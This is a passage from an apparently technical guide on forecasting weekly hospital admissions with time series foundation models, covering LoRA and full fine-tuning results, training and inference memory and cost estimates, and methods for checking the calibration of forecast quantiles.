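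Jerome and Simon's procedure probably made LoRA look worse than it needs to. They trained every model for at least 50 steps at a fixed learning rate, however short the series, and training continued even if the forecasts got worse. A careful user would have stopped sooner or gone back to the zero-shot model. Jerome and Simon also averaged each collection of series into one, so they did not test fine-tuning on many related series, where it would probably help most. Their results are a good reason not to fine-tune on one short series with default settings.

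*Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* did tune on groups of related series. Its data come from four records of organisational processes, two of them in hospitals, and the series count how often one step directly followed another each day. Each record covers between 307 and 726 days and gives between 21 and 149 series. The models forecast seven days ahead, and LoRA used a rank of only 2. Some of the average errors:

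| Model and data | Zero-shot | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt small, BPI2017 (business) | 7.72 | 7.74 | 8.58 |
| Chronos-Bolt small, sepsis cases | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.087 |
| Moirai-1.1 large, BPI2017 (business) | 9.29 | 8.27 | 9.25 |
| Moirai-1.1 large, BPI2019 (business) | 12.30 | 12.27 | 23.06 |

*Mean absolute error; lower is better.*

Full fine-tuning reduced Chronos-Bolt's error on the sepsis data by 13%, but nearly doubled Moirai's on BPI2019. LoRA caused no comparable increase in error, and its one clear gain was 11%. Switching to a newer model worked better than either method. Moirai 2.0 had a zero-shot error of 6.87 on BPI2017, compared with 8.27 for the much larger Moirai-1.1 with LoRA.

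In the study of building energy, fine-tuning cut some of Chronos's zero-shot errors by more than half, and LoRA mostly did better than full fine-tuning. But nobody has yet worked out which datasets will benefit. *Adapting Time Series Foundation Models through Data Mixtures* (2026) notes that there has been little work on how to fine-tune these models compared with language models, and that most of it tunes a model only for the series already at hand. The paper studies tuning on a collection of datasets to forecast other, related series. This would suit a region with only eight months of counts, which could use a model tuned on its neighbours' data.

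### How fine-tuning goes wrong on short series

A backtest of a tuned model must repeat the tuning as well as the forecasting. If the department tunes on all 156 weeks and then backtests on the last 52, the model has already been trained on the weeks used to test it. The department can avoid this by tuning only on weeks before the first test date, or by tuning again at each test date on the weeks before it, which takes longer.

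Overfitting is the most common failure. With a context of 52 weeks and a horizon of four, 156 weeks give 101 training windows, but almost all of them overlap and contain the same few peaks. The usual sign of overfitting is that the error on the tuning weeks keeps falling with more steps while the error on later weeks starts to rise. Another sign is that the results vary with the random seed. When Jerome and Simon repeated their LoRA runs on the full training data with different seeds, MASE varied by 0.066 on average, compared with 0.004 for the best zero-shot models. The department can check this by tuning three times with different seeds and comparing the forecasts.

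Fine-tuning can also erase what a model learned earlier, which is called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Foundation vs. Specialized Models*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned TimesFM-2.0 and Chronos-2 on four French energy datasets, one after another. Chronos-2's error on household electricity use was 1.83 just after training on those data, and 2.48 after further training on data for solar output, a single household and wind. TimesFM's results were almost the same. As a remedy, Karaouli and colleagues stored some earlier inputs with the model's forecasts for them, and penalised the model during later training if those forecasts changed. The final errors were then 1.86 for Chronos-2 and 1.65 for TimesFM.

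Some of what a model forgets during fine-tuning, such as patterns in wind power, may not matter to a department that needs only influenza forecasts, but some could be useful in an unusual winter. Das and colleagues suspect that forgetting is why fine-tuning did worse than giving the model examples on their smaller datasets. In a backtest, a tuned model with this problem should beat the zero-shot model in ordinary weeks but do worse in unusual ones. The department can also test both versions on series not used in the tuning, such as admissions for another respiratory disease, to see whether the tuned one has become worse.

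Choosing settings on too few windows makes the chosen setting look better than it is. Suppose the department tries five depths or ranks that are equally good, and chance moves each measured error by about 2 admissions. The lowest of the five measured errors will then be about 2.3 admissions below the true error on average. The apparent gain will shrink or disappear on dates that weren't used to choose the setting. The department therefore needs separate periods for fine-tuning, for choosing the settings and for the final test.

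The last problem is that the timing of a seasonal peak can change from year to year. Suppose admissions peaked in early January in both winters used for tuning, and the model's context or a covariate indicates the time of year. The model may learn that admissions fall from mid-January. If the next winter's peak comes in late February, it will then forecast a decline for weeks while admissions rise. Average error can hide this, so the department should look at each winter separately and check whether the errors between the expected and actual peaks all have the same sign. Testing on a single winter will miss the problem if that winter resembles the ones used for tuning. It helps to tune on two winters and test on the third, leaving out each winter in turn. Some of these runs use later winters to forecast earlier ones, so they can reveal the problem but do not give a fair estimate of accuracy.

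### When to fine-tune

Whether to fine-tune depends on how much history and how many related series are available, and on how the zero-shot forecast compares with the best local baseline, meaning the best model fitted to the user's own data. If a simple local model beats the foundation model, the series probably contains a pattern that the foundation model misses but could learn through fine-tuning.

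| Data | Zero-shot clearly beats the local baseline | Baseline is as good or better |
|---|---|---|
| Short history, few related series | Use the zero-shot forecast | Use the baseline, or average the two |
| Short history, dozens of related series | Use the zero-shot forecast; try the related series as context | Try LoRA at a low rank on all series together |
| Long history | Try LoRA, but expect a small gain | Try LoRA, then pruning or full fine-tuning |

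A series is "short" here if it has fewer than about 700 values or covers fewer than six cycles of the relevant season. Six cycles allow two each for tuning, choosing and testing. The 700 figure comes from Jerome and Simon, who advise against fine-tuning on shorter seasonal series and describe the threshold as rough. None of their datasets had between 579 and 4,383 training values, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range.

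They also recommend zero-shot forecasts for such short series, but the evidence is weaker. When the simple methods could use the full training history, they won on 4 of the 10 relevant datasets. Jerome and Simon also limited ARIMA and exponential smoothing to seasons of at most 24 steps, so neither could represent a yearly pattern in weekly data. The department should use its own backtest to choose between the zero-shot forecast and the baseline.

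The department should not fine-tune on one region's 156 weekly counts. All fifty regions together provide 7,800 counts, enough to try LoRA at a rank of 4, but they still cover only three winters. If fine-tuning reduced an average error of 21 admissions by 5%, the gain would be about one admission, and the department's backtest can reliably detect only gains of about nine or more. The zero-shot model is therefore the safer default.

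## Working out the compute, memory and money needed

A zero-shot forecast needs memory for the model's parameters and a little more for the calculation. Fine-tuning can need many times as much. A training run that exceeds the available memory stops with an error, so the department should estimate how much memory it will need before it buys or rents a machine.

### The memory needed for training

Most people train these models on a graphics card, or GPU, which does many multiplications at once and has its own memory. Gaming cards typically have 6 to 24 GB, and data-centre cards often have 48 or 80. During training, this memory has to hold:

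- the weights, which is another name for the model's parameters
- the gradients, one for each trained parameter
- the optimiser state, a record that the training procedure keeps for each trained parameter
- the activations, which are the intermediate results of each layer

The usual training procedure, Adam, keeps two running averages for each parameter $\theta$, one of its gradient $g$ and one of the squared gradient. Apart from a correction in the first steps, each update is

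$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\epsilon$ are fixed numbers. Adam therefore has to store $m$ and $v$ as well as $\theta$ and $g$. A 32-bit number takes 4 bytes, so the four together take 16 bytes per trained parameter. (Training partly in 16-bit numbers often saves nothing here, because the software usually keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights as well.)

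The Forecasting Company lists TimesFM-3 at 331 million parameters and the largest Toto 2.0 at 2.45 billion. Multiplying by 16 bytes gives 5.3 GB and 39 GB before activations. With LoRA, only the added matrices need gradients and optimiser state. If they amount to 1.6% of the model, the sums are:

| GB | TimesFM-3, all parameters | TimesFM-3, LoRA | Toto 2.0, all parameters | Toto 2.0, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
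| Weights | 1.32 | 1.35 | 9.8 | 9.96 |
| Gradients | 1.32 | 0.02 | 9.8 | 0.16 |
| Adam's two averages | 2.65 | 0.04 | 19.6 | 0.31 |
| Total before activations | 5.3 | 1.4 | 39.2 | 10.4 |

LoRA trains about a sixtieth as many parameters as full fine-tuning but still needs about a quarter of the memory, because the frozen weights must also be held in memory. For Toto 2.0, full fine-tuning needs a data-centre GPU, while LoRA fits on a 24 GB gaming GPU.

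### Why activations don't shrink with LoRA

Calculating the gradient for LoRA's matrix $A$ requires the layer's input $x$, so the software has to store that input from the forward pass until the backward pass. It also has to store other intermediate results from the frozen layers, because the gradient passes back through them to reach the adapted matrices in earlier layers. Freezing the weights removes some of this storage, but most of it remains.

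A rough formula for 32-bit numbers is

$$\text{activation memory} \approx 4 \times B \times S \times n \times L \times c \times d \ \text{ bytes}.$$

$B$ is the batch size (the number of training windows the model processes at once), $S$ is the number of series in each window and $n$ is the number of patches per series. The model has $L$ layers, represents each patch as a vector of $d$ numbers and stores $c$ such vectors per patch in each layer. The memory is proportional to the batch size, the number of series and the context length. Attention can add memory that grows with the square of the context length, unless the software avoids storing the full table of attention weights.

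Timestral's largest model has 24 layers and uses 768 numbers per patch. If $c$ is 20, each patch needs about 1.5 MB. A window of 52 weeks plus a four-week horizon makes three patches per region, so one window with all fifty regions needs 0.2 GB. A batch of 32 hourly series, each with a context of 8,192 steps, needs about 12 GB. For that batch, LoRA would reduce the rest of the memory from 3.3 GB to 0.9 GB, but the total only from about 15.5 GB to 13 GB.

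Measurements on language models agree with this. *Nonlinearity as Rank* (2026) tuned an 8-billion-parameter model with LoRA and with a variant that trained 8.7 times fewer parameters. The variant reduced peak memory by only 223 MB out of about 32,000 MB (0.7%). *CARE-LoRA* (2026) compressed the stored activations instead and saved roughly 20% of the total. In *Frozen Factor or Spectral Band?* (2026), a 20 GB card could train a 7-billion-parameter model on sequences of 384 tokens but ran out of memory at 2,048 tokens, regardless of which LoRA matrices were trained.

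If a run does not fit in memory, the easiest fix is to use a smaller batch. The software can add up the gradients from several small batches before each update, which gives nearly the same result as one large batch but takes longer. Gradient checkpointing also reduces memory use, by discarding most activations and recalculating them during the backward pass.

### Measured fine-tuning costs

Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, fine-tuned Chronos-2 on 54 energy datasets using LoRA with a rank of 8, a batch size of 8 and 1,000 steps. On a 48 GB data-centre GPU, the median run took 1.3 minutes, and nine in ten took less than 8.6 minutes. Peak GPU memory had a median of 2.2 GB but ranged from 1.7 GB to 49.7 GB. The highest figure nearly filled the card. The model, rank and batch size were the same in every run, so the variation must come mainly from the length of the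 inputs and the number of covariates. A user should therefore measure memory on the largest dataset, with all its covariates, before starting a long series of runs.

Training new models took longer, with a median of 8.1 minutes for XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, and 37.9 minutes for random forests. These times seem to include a search over 250 combinations of settings, so training with default settings would be much quicker. Both methods were also less accurate, with median normalised errors of 0.611 for XGBoost and 0.696 for random forests, compared with 0.472 for zero-shot Chronos-2 with covariates.

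LoRA saves memory more reliably than time. *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think* (2025) found that a LoRA training step sometimes took longer than a full fine-tuning step on an Nvidia A100, another data-centre card. LoRA's extra matrices add operations that are too small to use the card efficiently.

### Measured forecasting costs

How long a forecast takes depends heavily on how many forecasts the user requests at once. *A Verifier from the Past* (Choudhry, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) timed three models on an H100, one of Nvidia's fastest data-centre cards, with contexts of about 650 to 700 steps.

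| Model | 1 forecast | 100 forecasts | 10,000 forecasts | Peak memory for 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 14 ms | 20 ms | 1.7 s | 0.5 GB |
| TiRex-2 | 56 ms | 212 ms | 17.7 s | 6.4 GB |
| Toto 2.0 (2.5B) | 133 ms | 319 ms | 28.5 s | 11.1 GB |

*ms = milliseconds.*

Chronos-2 took only 1.4 times as long to make 100 forecasts as to make one, because the graphics card processes a whole batch in parallel. Backtests benefit most from this. Choudhry and colleagues ran the 22,272 passes of a backtest through Chronos-2 in 4.5 seconds by batching them, compared with 5.4 minutes one at a time. Backtests are therefore best written to give the model many regions and dates in each call.

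TiRex-2 was slower partly because the tested version pads every input to 9,120 steps, so it would need as much computation for the department's 156 weeks as for a context of 8,192 steps.

A GPU is convenient but not necessary. *Timestral* gives figures for all four of Mistral's models, for 96-step forecasts from 2,048 past values:

| Model | Size of weights | One forecast, 8 processor threads | Series per second, one processor core | Series per second, H100 |
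|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timestral, 5M | 21 MB | 17 ms | 106 | 18,770 |
| Timestral, 28M | 111 MB | 31 ms | 24 | 10,730 |
| Timestral, 123M | 490 MB | 85 ms | 5.9 | 4,990 |
| Timestral, 209M | 837 MB | 113 ms | 3.5 | 3,650 |

One core could forecast the department's fifty regions in about half a second with the smallest model and about 14 seconds with the largest. The department's shorter context would reduce these times. Mistral's announcement gives 10 ms for the smallest model and 140 ms for the largest on what appears to be the same task.

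Other models also run on modest machines. Obermeier and colleagues ran forecasts with covariates on eight cores of a desktop processor, which took a median of 1.4 seconds with Chronos-2 and 1.1 seconds with TiRex-2. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) ran TimesFM-3, Chronos-2 and the first TiRex on a GTX 1660 Ti, a gaming graphics card from 2019. In *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge*, Pichler, Podest and colleagues (2026) updated TiRex-2's forecasts in about 120 ms on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card. The largest Toto 2.0 model, whose weights take up more than 9 GB, did not fit in the Pi's 8 GB of memory.

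A model that loads successfully can still run out of memory when it forecasts. In *Towards Reliable Zero-Shot Crowd Forecasting* (2026), every model needed less than 1 GB to load on an ordinary processor, but Chronos-2 used much more during its first forecast. A shortage of memory can also change the forecasts without stopping the program. When *It's TIME* (2026) tested 12 models on a 24 GB card, the software for Moirai switched to forecasting each series separately, ignoring the others, whenever the related series did not fit in memory together.

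Longer contexts and more series slow down forecasting as well as training. Timestral's time per forecast roughly doubles between 128 and 2,048 past values, then increases by a further factor of 9 to 12 by 32,768. Forecasting 32 series jointly takes 7 to 15 times as long as forecasting one. Covariates known in advance add more time than additional targets do. Forecasting one target with seven such covariates takes almost twice as long as forecasting eight targets.

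Using a very long context often adds cost without improving accuracy. Pichler and colleagues tested nine models on ten tasks with more than 50,000 time steps. None became more accurate on average when given a longer context than it was trained with, and most became less accurate.

Choudhry and colleagues use extra computing time to gain some accuracy in another way. They give the model altered versions of the context, for example with older values removed, and backtest each version on the series' own past. They then average the ordinary forecast with those from up to three versions that did better. At the highest setting, Chronos-2's MASE fell by 1.0% on GIFT-Eval, where it needed about nine times as many passes, and by 5.0% on fev-bench. Choosing the versions at random made the GIFT-Eval error 4.8% worse, so the improvement depends on the backtest, not just on averaging more forecasts. The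 whole procedure took 14.3 seconds for 10,000 forecasts, half as long as a single pass through the largest Toto 2.0, which was still slightly more accurate on GIFT-Eval.

### TimeGPT's speed claim

Garza and colleagues reported in 2023 that TimeGPT needed 0.6 ms per series, statistical methods needed 600 ms, and machine learning models trained on many series needed 57 ms. At those speeds, 300,000 series, about the size of their test set, would take TimeGPT 3 minutes, the statistical methods 50 hours and the machine learning models just under 5 hours.

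The figures cover different work. TimeGPT's figure is for forecasting alone, on a GPU. The other two include fitting or training, and Garza and colleagues don't specify the hardware for them. They sped up the statistical methods with Numba, a tool mostly used on CPUs, so part of the thousandfold difference probably comes from the hardware.

Counting training time for the other methods is partly fair, since a TimeGPT user doesn't have to do any training. But a model trained on many series can make forecasts for months before it needs retraining. If the 57 ms is nearly all training and the user retrains every 13 weeks, the average is about 4.4 ms per weekly forecast, or 7 times TimeGPT's figure instead of 95 times. Spreading out the training time this way makes less difference for exponential smoothing and ARIMA, which users refit for each forecast.

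The comparison leaves out Nixtla's own training, which took several days on a cluster of GPUs. This is reasonable for measuring how long a user waits, since Nixtla trained the model once for all its customers, but it understates the total computation. Customers pay for the training indirectly through the price. The 0.6 ms also excludes the time to send data to Nixtla and, it seems, the additional forecasts of recent data that TimeGPT uses to calculate its intervals.

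Other choices about what to measure can reverse the result. In *The Complexity Router* (2026), 95% of forecasts finished within 283 ms for one foundation model and 1,764 ms for another, both on a GPU, compared with 0.13 ms and 9.03 ms for two small trained networks on an ordinary processor. These times exclude training the small networks, and the paper warns that the hardware differs and that the foundation models may have handled one series at a time.

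A speed comparison is fairer when everything a user needs is run on one machine. Nicolaysen did this and found Timestral about 10 times as fast as seasonal ARIMA. The difference matters to a company that has to forecast 100,000 series every 15 minutes. By Mistral's figures, that would take 2 to 32 processor cores, depending on model size. ARIMA at 2 seconds per series would need more than 200 cores.

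### What fifty weekly series would cost

Suppose the department forecasts all fifty regions every week and repeats its backtest every three months to check the model against new data and software. The weekly forecasts come to 2,600 a year. Each backtest covers 49 dates and fifty regions, which takes 2,450 forecasts, so four backtests take 9,800. The total is 12,400 forecasts a year, almost four-fifths of them for backtests. The backtests also provide the past errors needed to correct the intervals, so correction adds hardly any computation unless the model changes.

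ARIMA took about 2 seconds per series in Nicolaysen's test, which adds up to 7 hours a year, but his model had a fixed structure. Searching for the best structure with a 52-week season could easily take ten times as long, or 69 hours. An office computer with eight cores could do that in about 9 hours. At 1.4 seconds per forecast, Chronos-2 would need 4.8 hours a year on a desktop processor, even without batching.

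Monthly fine-tuning takes 12 scheduled runs a year. Four backtests a year add another 48, because each repeats the tuning for 12 months. Using three random seeds for every run brings the total to 180. At 1.3 to 8.6 minutes each, these runs would take between 4 and 26 hours on a GPU.

The table adds staff time, assuming $60 per hour of work and $2 per hour for a rented GPU. These rates and the hours below are assumptions for readers to replace with their own. Every option includes 52 hours a year for checking the weekly data and forecasts and 16 hours for the backtests. Set-up takes 40 hours for ARIMA, 30 for the zero-shot model, 60 for the tuned model and 20 for a hosted service. Each monthly tuning takes another 3 hours.

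| Option | Computing per year | Staff hours, first year | Cost, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA on an office computer | 7 to 69 hours | 108 | $6,480 |
| Open model, zero-shot, on an office computer | Up to 5 hours | 98 | $5,880 |
| The same model, tuned monthly | 4 to 26 more hours on a rented GPU ($8 to $52) | 164 | About $9,900 |
| Hosted service | None of its own | 88 | $5,280 plus the fee |

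*The office computer costs nothing extra because the department already has one.*

Fees for hosted services depend on the contract, so the department should work out the most it would pay before asking for a quote. On these assumptions, a hosted service is cheaper than the zero-shot model in the first year if the fee is below $600, or about 5 cents for each of the 12,400 forecasts. From the second year, there are no set-up hours to save, so the fee is worth paying only for better forecasts or to avoid maintaining the software. The quote should cover the backtests as well as the weekly forecasts, and state whether the service charges for the additional forecasts used to produce its intervals.

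A department that already keeps its data in BigQuery, Google's online database, can also forecast with a database command. Jain and Sen describe this command, which uses TimesFM-2.5. It could reduce the set-up to a few hours, but TimesFM-2.5 cannot use covariates. Jain and Sen announced in August 2026 that TimesFM-3 would follow.

The ranking of the cheaper options depends mostly on what the staff already know. A statistician who has used ARIMA for years might set it up in 20 hours instead of 40, which would make it cheaper than the zero-shot model. Computing costs are too small to matter for any of the four options.

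The other options are close, but monthly tuning costs about $4,000 more than using the same model zero-shot. Nearly all of the extra money goes to staff, and the department's backtest probably could not detect the gain from tuning.

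## Checking whether the stated uncertainty is right

The department now uses a zero-shot model by default and will plan beds from its upper quantiles. If the department staffs for the 90% quantile, it expects to run short one week in ten. A low average error does not guarantee that rate, and even with the most accurate model in the backtest, the department could still run short one week in four.

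### Coverage by level and by horizon

The backtest holds the data for this check, since it records the model's quantiles for every past forecast date and the count that followed. The simplest check is to take one interval, such as the 80% interval between the 10% and 90% quantiles, and compute its coverage, the share of counts that fell inside it, separately for each number of weeks ahead. Coverage can change with the horizon. In *TinyCast* (2026), the paper on a very small forecasting model, the model's 80% interval contained 83.0% of outcomes at short horizons, 67.4% at medium ones and 60.0% at long ones. The pooled figure of 68.0% would mislead anyone who needs only short forecasts, for which the intervals were slightly too wide.

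Coverage can also be right when both ends of the interval are wrong. The department should therefore check each quantile separately, by plotting its stated probability against the share of outcomes that fell below it. For a calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. The table gives three such curves, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Stated probability | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Coverage of 80% interval |
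|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| Intervals too narrow | 18% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 82% | 64% |
| Forecasts too low | 2% | 17% | 35% | 55% | 82% | 80% |

The model in the last row has perfect interval coverage, but admissions exceed its 90% quantile in 18% of weeks, nearly twice the 10% the department planned for. For this reason, the paper on The Forecasting Company's model, *t0*, reports coverage for each quantile as well as each interval. Coverage was 1.6 and 2.2 percentage points too low for the model's two intervals, and within 1.4 points of the stated level for all eleven quantiles. Other new models do much worse. *Morpheus-2.0* (2026) describes one with the pattern in the middle row, whose 80% interval contained only 49.3% of outcomes.

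Some papers show the same information as a histogram. For each outcome, they compute the probability the forecast gave to values up to that outcome. If the model is calibrated, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. *Systematic Evaluation of TabPFN-TS and Chronos-2 for Zero-Shot Heat Load Forecasting* (2026) found too many of Chronos-2's probabilities in the highest bar for both heating networks it tested, which means demand exceeded the upper quantiles too often. Chronos-2 still had a better CRPS than TabPFN-TS in both networks, but a hospital planner would care more about how often demand exceeds the upper quantiles than about CRPS.

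Intervals can have the right coverage and still be too wide to be useful. If weekly admissions in the region were between 5 and 160 in 80% of past weeks, a department that states "5 to 160" every week will have about the right coverage but learn nothing about how many beds it needs next week. It should therefore also compare interval widths, on the same weeks and at the same horizon, and prefer the narrower intervals among models whose coverage is about right.

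### What 52 weeks can prove

The test year gives 52 forecasts for one week ahead. If a 90% interval is correct and the weeks are independent, the standard error of its measured coverage is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{52}} = 0.042,$$

or about 4 points. Suppose 43 of the 52 outcomes fell inside, which is 83%. This looks poor, but a correct interval would miss nine or more times in about 7% of such years. To tell a true coverage of 83% from 90% four times in five, the department would need about 167 independent weeks, or more than three years of testing.

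Misses in real weeks are not independent, because an outbreak that exceeds the model's forecast one week will probably exceed it the next week too. If misses in consecutive weeks have a correlation of $\rho$, and the correlation fades geometrically over longer gaps, the standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)}$. With a $\rho$ of 0.5, it rises from 4.2 to 7.2 points, and 83% is then only about one standard error below 90%.

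Adding the other regions helps less than the count of 2,600 forecasts suggests. The standard error is 0.6 points if all the forecasts are independent, but 2.3 points if misses in two regions in the same week have a correlation of 0.3. Runs of bad weeks would raise it further.

With a *block bootstrap*, the department doesn't need to guess these correlations. It randomly draws blocks of several consecutive weeks from its backtest, keeping all regions together, until it has an artificial year. It computes the coverage for that year, repeats the process a thousand times and looks at how much the results vary. The heat-load study used this method with seven-day blocks to put ranges on its accuracy figures.

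### Five foundation models against two baselines

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic test of whether foundation models are calibrated. They compared zero-shot forecasts from Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong with forecasts from ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network they had trained on the target data. The models forecast 64 steps ahead on six datasets, producing over 450,000 forecasts, most of them overlapping.

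They used three measures. The *probabilistic calibration error* is the average distance from the diagonal in the plot described above:

$$\text{PCE} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{q\in\{0.1,\dots,0.9\}}\left|\,q - \hat p(q)\,\right|,$$

where $\hat p(q)$ is the share of outcomes at or below the $q$ quantile. The *centered calibration error* shows the direction. It is the stated level minus the coverage, averaged over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals, so a positive value means that too many outcomes fell outside (overconfidence). The *scaled interval width* divides the width of an interval by the width of the range that holds the same share of the actual values.

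The average distance from the diagonal can reveal a problem that interval coverage can miss. In the invented table, the forecasts that are too low are on average 11.8 points from the diagonal across the five levels. Yet their 80% interval has exactly the right coverage, and their 40% interval has coverage only 2 points too low.

| Data | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
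| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2 to 1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.1 to 5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1 to 5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Heart rate, every second | 4.8 to 7.7 | 12.1 | 20.4 |
| Crime reports, daily | 1.4 to 3.5 | 10.3 | 16.8 |
| Patent filings, monthly | 15.4 to 25.9 | 24.2 | 24.7 |

*Probabilistic calibration error in percentage points; lower is better.*

On the first five datasets, every foundation model was better calibrated than both baselines, though none was the best on all five. Their centered errors ranged from −6.1 to +10.5 points, with no consistent lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence. Image and language models, by contrast, tend to be overconfident. Adler and colleagues think this is because forecasting models train on the quantile loss, which directly rewards calibration. On patent filings, however, all the models were overconfident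 when forecasting up to five years ahead.

The comparison with ARIMA is weaker than it looks. Adler and colleagues also ran the models on random noise, where the spread of the noise determines the correct interval. ARIMA made the best point forecasts on these data, but its intervals were 2.03 times as wide as they should have been. An ARIMA model fitted to noise should estimate its spread almost perfectly, so the software probably made an error in converting the model's output into quantiles. Hyndman's complaint about poorly implemented statistical baselines seems to apply here. This problem doesn't affect the foundation models' own low errors, and N-BEATS is a fairer comparison.

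The glucose data show why all of these measures are necessary. ARIMA had the best quantile loss despite the worst calibration, because quantile loss also rewards accurate medians and narrow intervals. The foundation models were well calibrated, but four of the five produced intervals more than 90% as wide as the overall range of the data, which is too wide to be informative.

Adler and colleagues loosely treat errors below 5 points as good and errors above 15 as poor. The department cannot apply this scale to a single region, because over 52 independent weeks even a perfectly calibrated model would have an average error of about 4.7 points by chance.

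### Output type and step-by-step forecasts

To isolate the effect of the output type, Adler and colleagues froze each model's network and trained new output layers on the same data. Quantiles, a Student-t distribution and a mixture of distributions were about equally well calibrated. A normal distribution was worse, with intervals that were consistently too wide. Nearly all current models output quantiles, so the output type rarely affects the choice between them.

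How a model extends its forecast has a larger effect on calibration. Adler and colleagues had Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 forecast 256 steps in blocks, using each block's output as context for the next. All three models became overconfident, and more so with shorter blocks. When the forecast continued along one path per quantile, as t0 and Chronos-2 do beyond their limit, the centered error was often above 15 points for blocks of 16 or 32 steps. Continuing along 100 randomly sampled paths improved calibration but took more computation. TiRex and YingLong, which do not feed forecasts back, showed no clear bias toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

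Sampled paths were still too narrow, probably because the software draws each step within a block independently. Real admissions stay above or below expectations for weeks at a time, but in a path drawn this way the highs and lows partly cancel before the next block begins. *Morpheus-2.0* reports that coverage in the model's best version falls slowly, from 76.9% at short horizons to 73.8% at long ones, and links this to feeding back only the median. None of this affects the department's four-week forecast, which fits into a single block.

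### What pooling hides

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) tested 14 models on 55 of GIFT-Eval's configurations and calculated the calibration error in three ways. The first pools all horizons before comparing stated and observed frequencies, as Adler and colleagues did. The second compares them at each horizon separately and averages the errors. The third also separates the forecasts by their value. For example, among all weeks in which a model puts its 90% quantile near 130 admissions, 90% of outcomes should be below it. Each calculation gives an error at least as large as the previous one, because it removes a way for errors to cancel.

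| Model | Output | Pooled | By horizon | By horizon and forecast value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1, large | Mixture | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 6.3 | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 6.4 | 9.2 | 12.3 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Quantiles | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| First Chronos, base | Bins | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial | Sampled paths | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

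*Average calibration error in percentage points; lower is better.*

The way a model represents its forecast made a difference, but output type alone does not explain the results. Mixtures and quantiles did about equally well, as they did in Adler and colleagues' experiment. The first Chronos and TabPFN-TS both assign probabilities to bins, yet the first Chronos had a much larger error, perhaps because it generates one value at a time. Sundial, which generates whole paths, was badly overconfident: its 80% interval contained only 40% of outcomes. Drawing 500 paths instead of 100 hardly changed this. Sundial was the only model of its kind in the test, so this result is weak evidence about the method in general.

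Pooling coverage over the whole forecast horizon can hide large errors at individual hours. On hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, the smallest Moirai model had a pooled error of only 0.8 points. But its coverage rose and fell with the time of day, and errors of up to 38 points cancelled out over the 48-hour horizon. Anyone planning for a particular hour would have faced the full error for that hour. Across 21 configurations, the error at the worst horizon rose from 13.0 points on short tasks to 29.7 on long ones, while the pooled error rose only from 5.6 to 9.7.

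Separating forecasts by value revealed a different pattern in several models and datasets. High forecasts tended to be too high and low forecasts too low. When the small Moirai model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. When a small version of the first Chronos predicted congestion, 29% of speeds exceeded its 90% quantile. If the same happened with influenza, the department would hold too many beds when forecasts were high and too few when they were low. It can check for this by sorting its forecasts by their 90% quantile, splitting them into five equal groups and computing the coverage in each.

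With so little data, the department would have to treat the result with caution. In datasets with fewer than 50 forecast windows, separating by value added 6.3 points of error on average, of which chance alone would produce 4.3. If a small region has no influenza admissions all summer, the plot also shows a large error where there is none, because a perfect forecast puts every quantile at zero and every outcome then counts as "at or below" all of them. It is best to check weeks with no admissions separately.

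The tails need a separate check if the department has to submit 1% and 99% quantiles. Chronos-2's error was 5.8 points at the 10% quantile and 1.0 point at the 1% quantile, but the second error is larger relative to its level, since it is as large as the level itself. Ansari and colleagues, who developed Chronos-2, report that it was the best calibrated in 23 of 24 comparisons at the 90%, 95% and 98% levels. They compared it only with models that offer quantiles that extreme, and one of their two measures was the weighted interval score, which measures accuracy as well as calibration.

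### Recurrent networks and transformers at long horizons

In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas (2026) tested six foundation models on three series: vehicle counts per second at a Romanian junction, Poland's hourly electricity load and the daily price of a US share fund. They measured how far the share of outcomes outside an 80% interval was from the stated 20%, so 0 is perfect.

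On the vehicle counts, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 were almost perfectly calibrated 10 seconds ahead. At 1,800 seconds, their calibration errors were 0.73 and 0.56, so their 80% intervals contained only about 7% and 24% of outcomes. The error for TiRex, which uses a recurrent xLSTM network, stayed below 0.06 at every horizon, and was between 0.01 and 0.04 on the Polish electricity data. Michael and colleagues conclude that xLSTM models stay calibrated as the horizon grows, while patch-based transformers do not.

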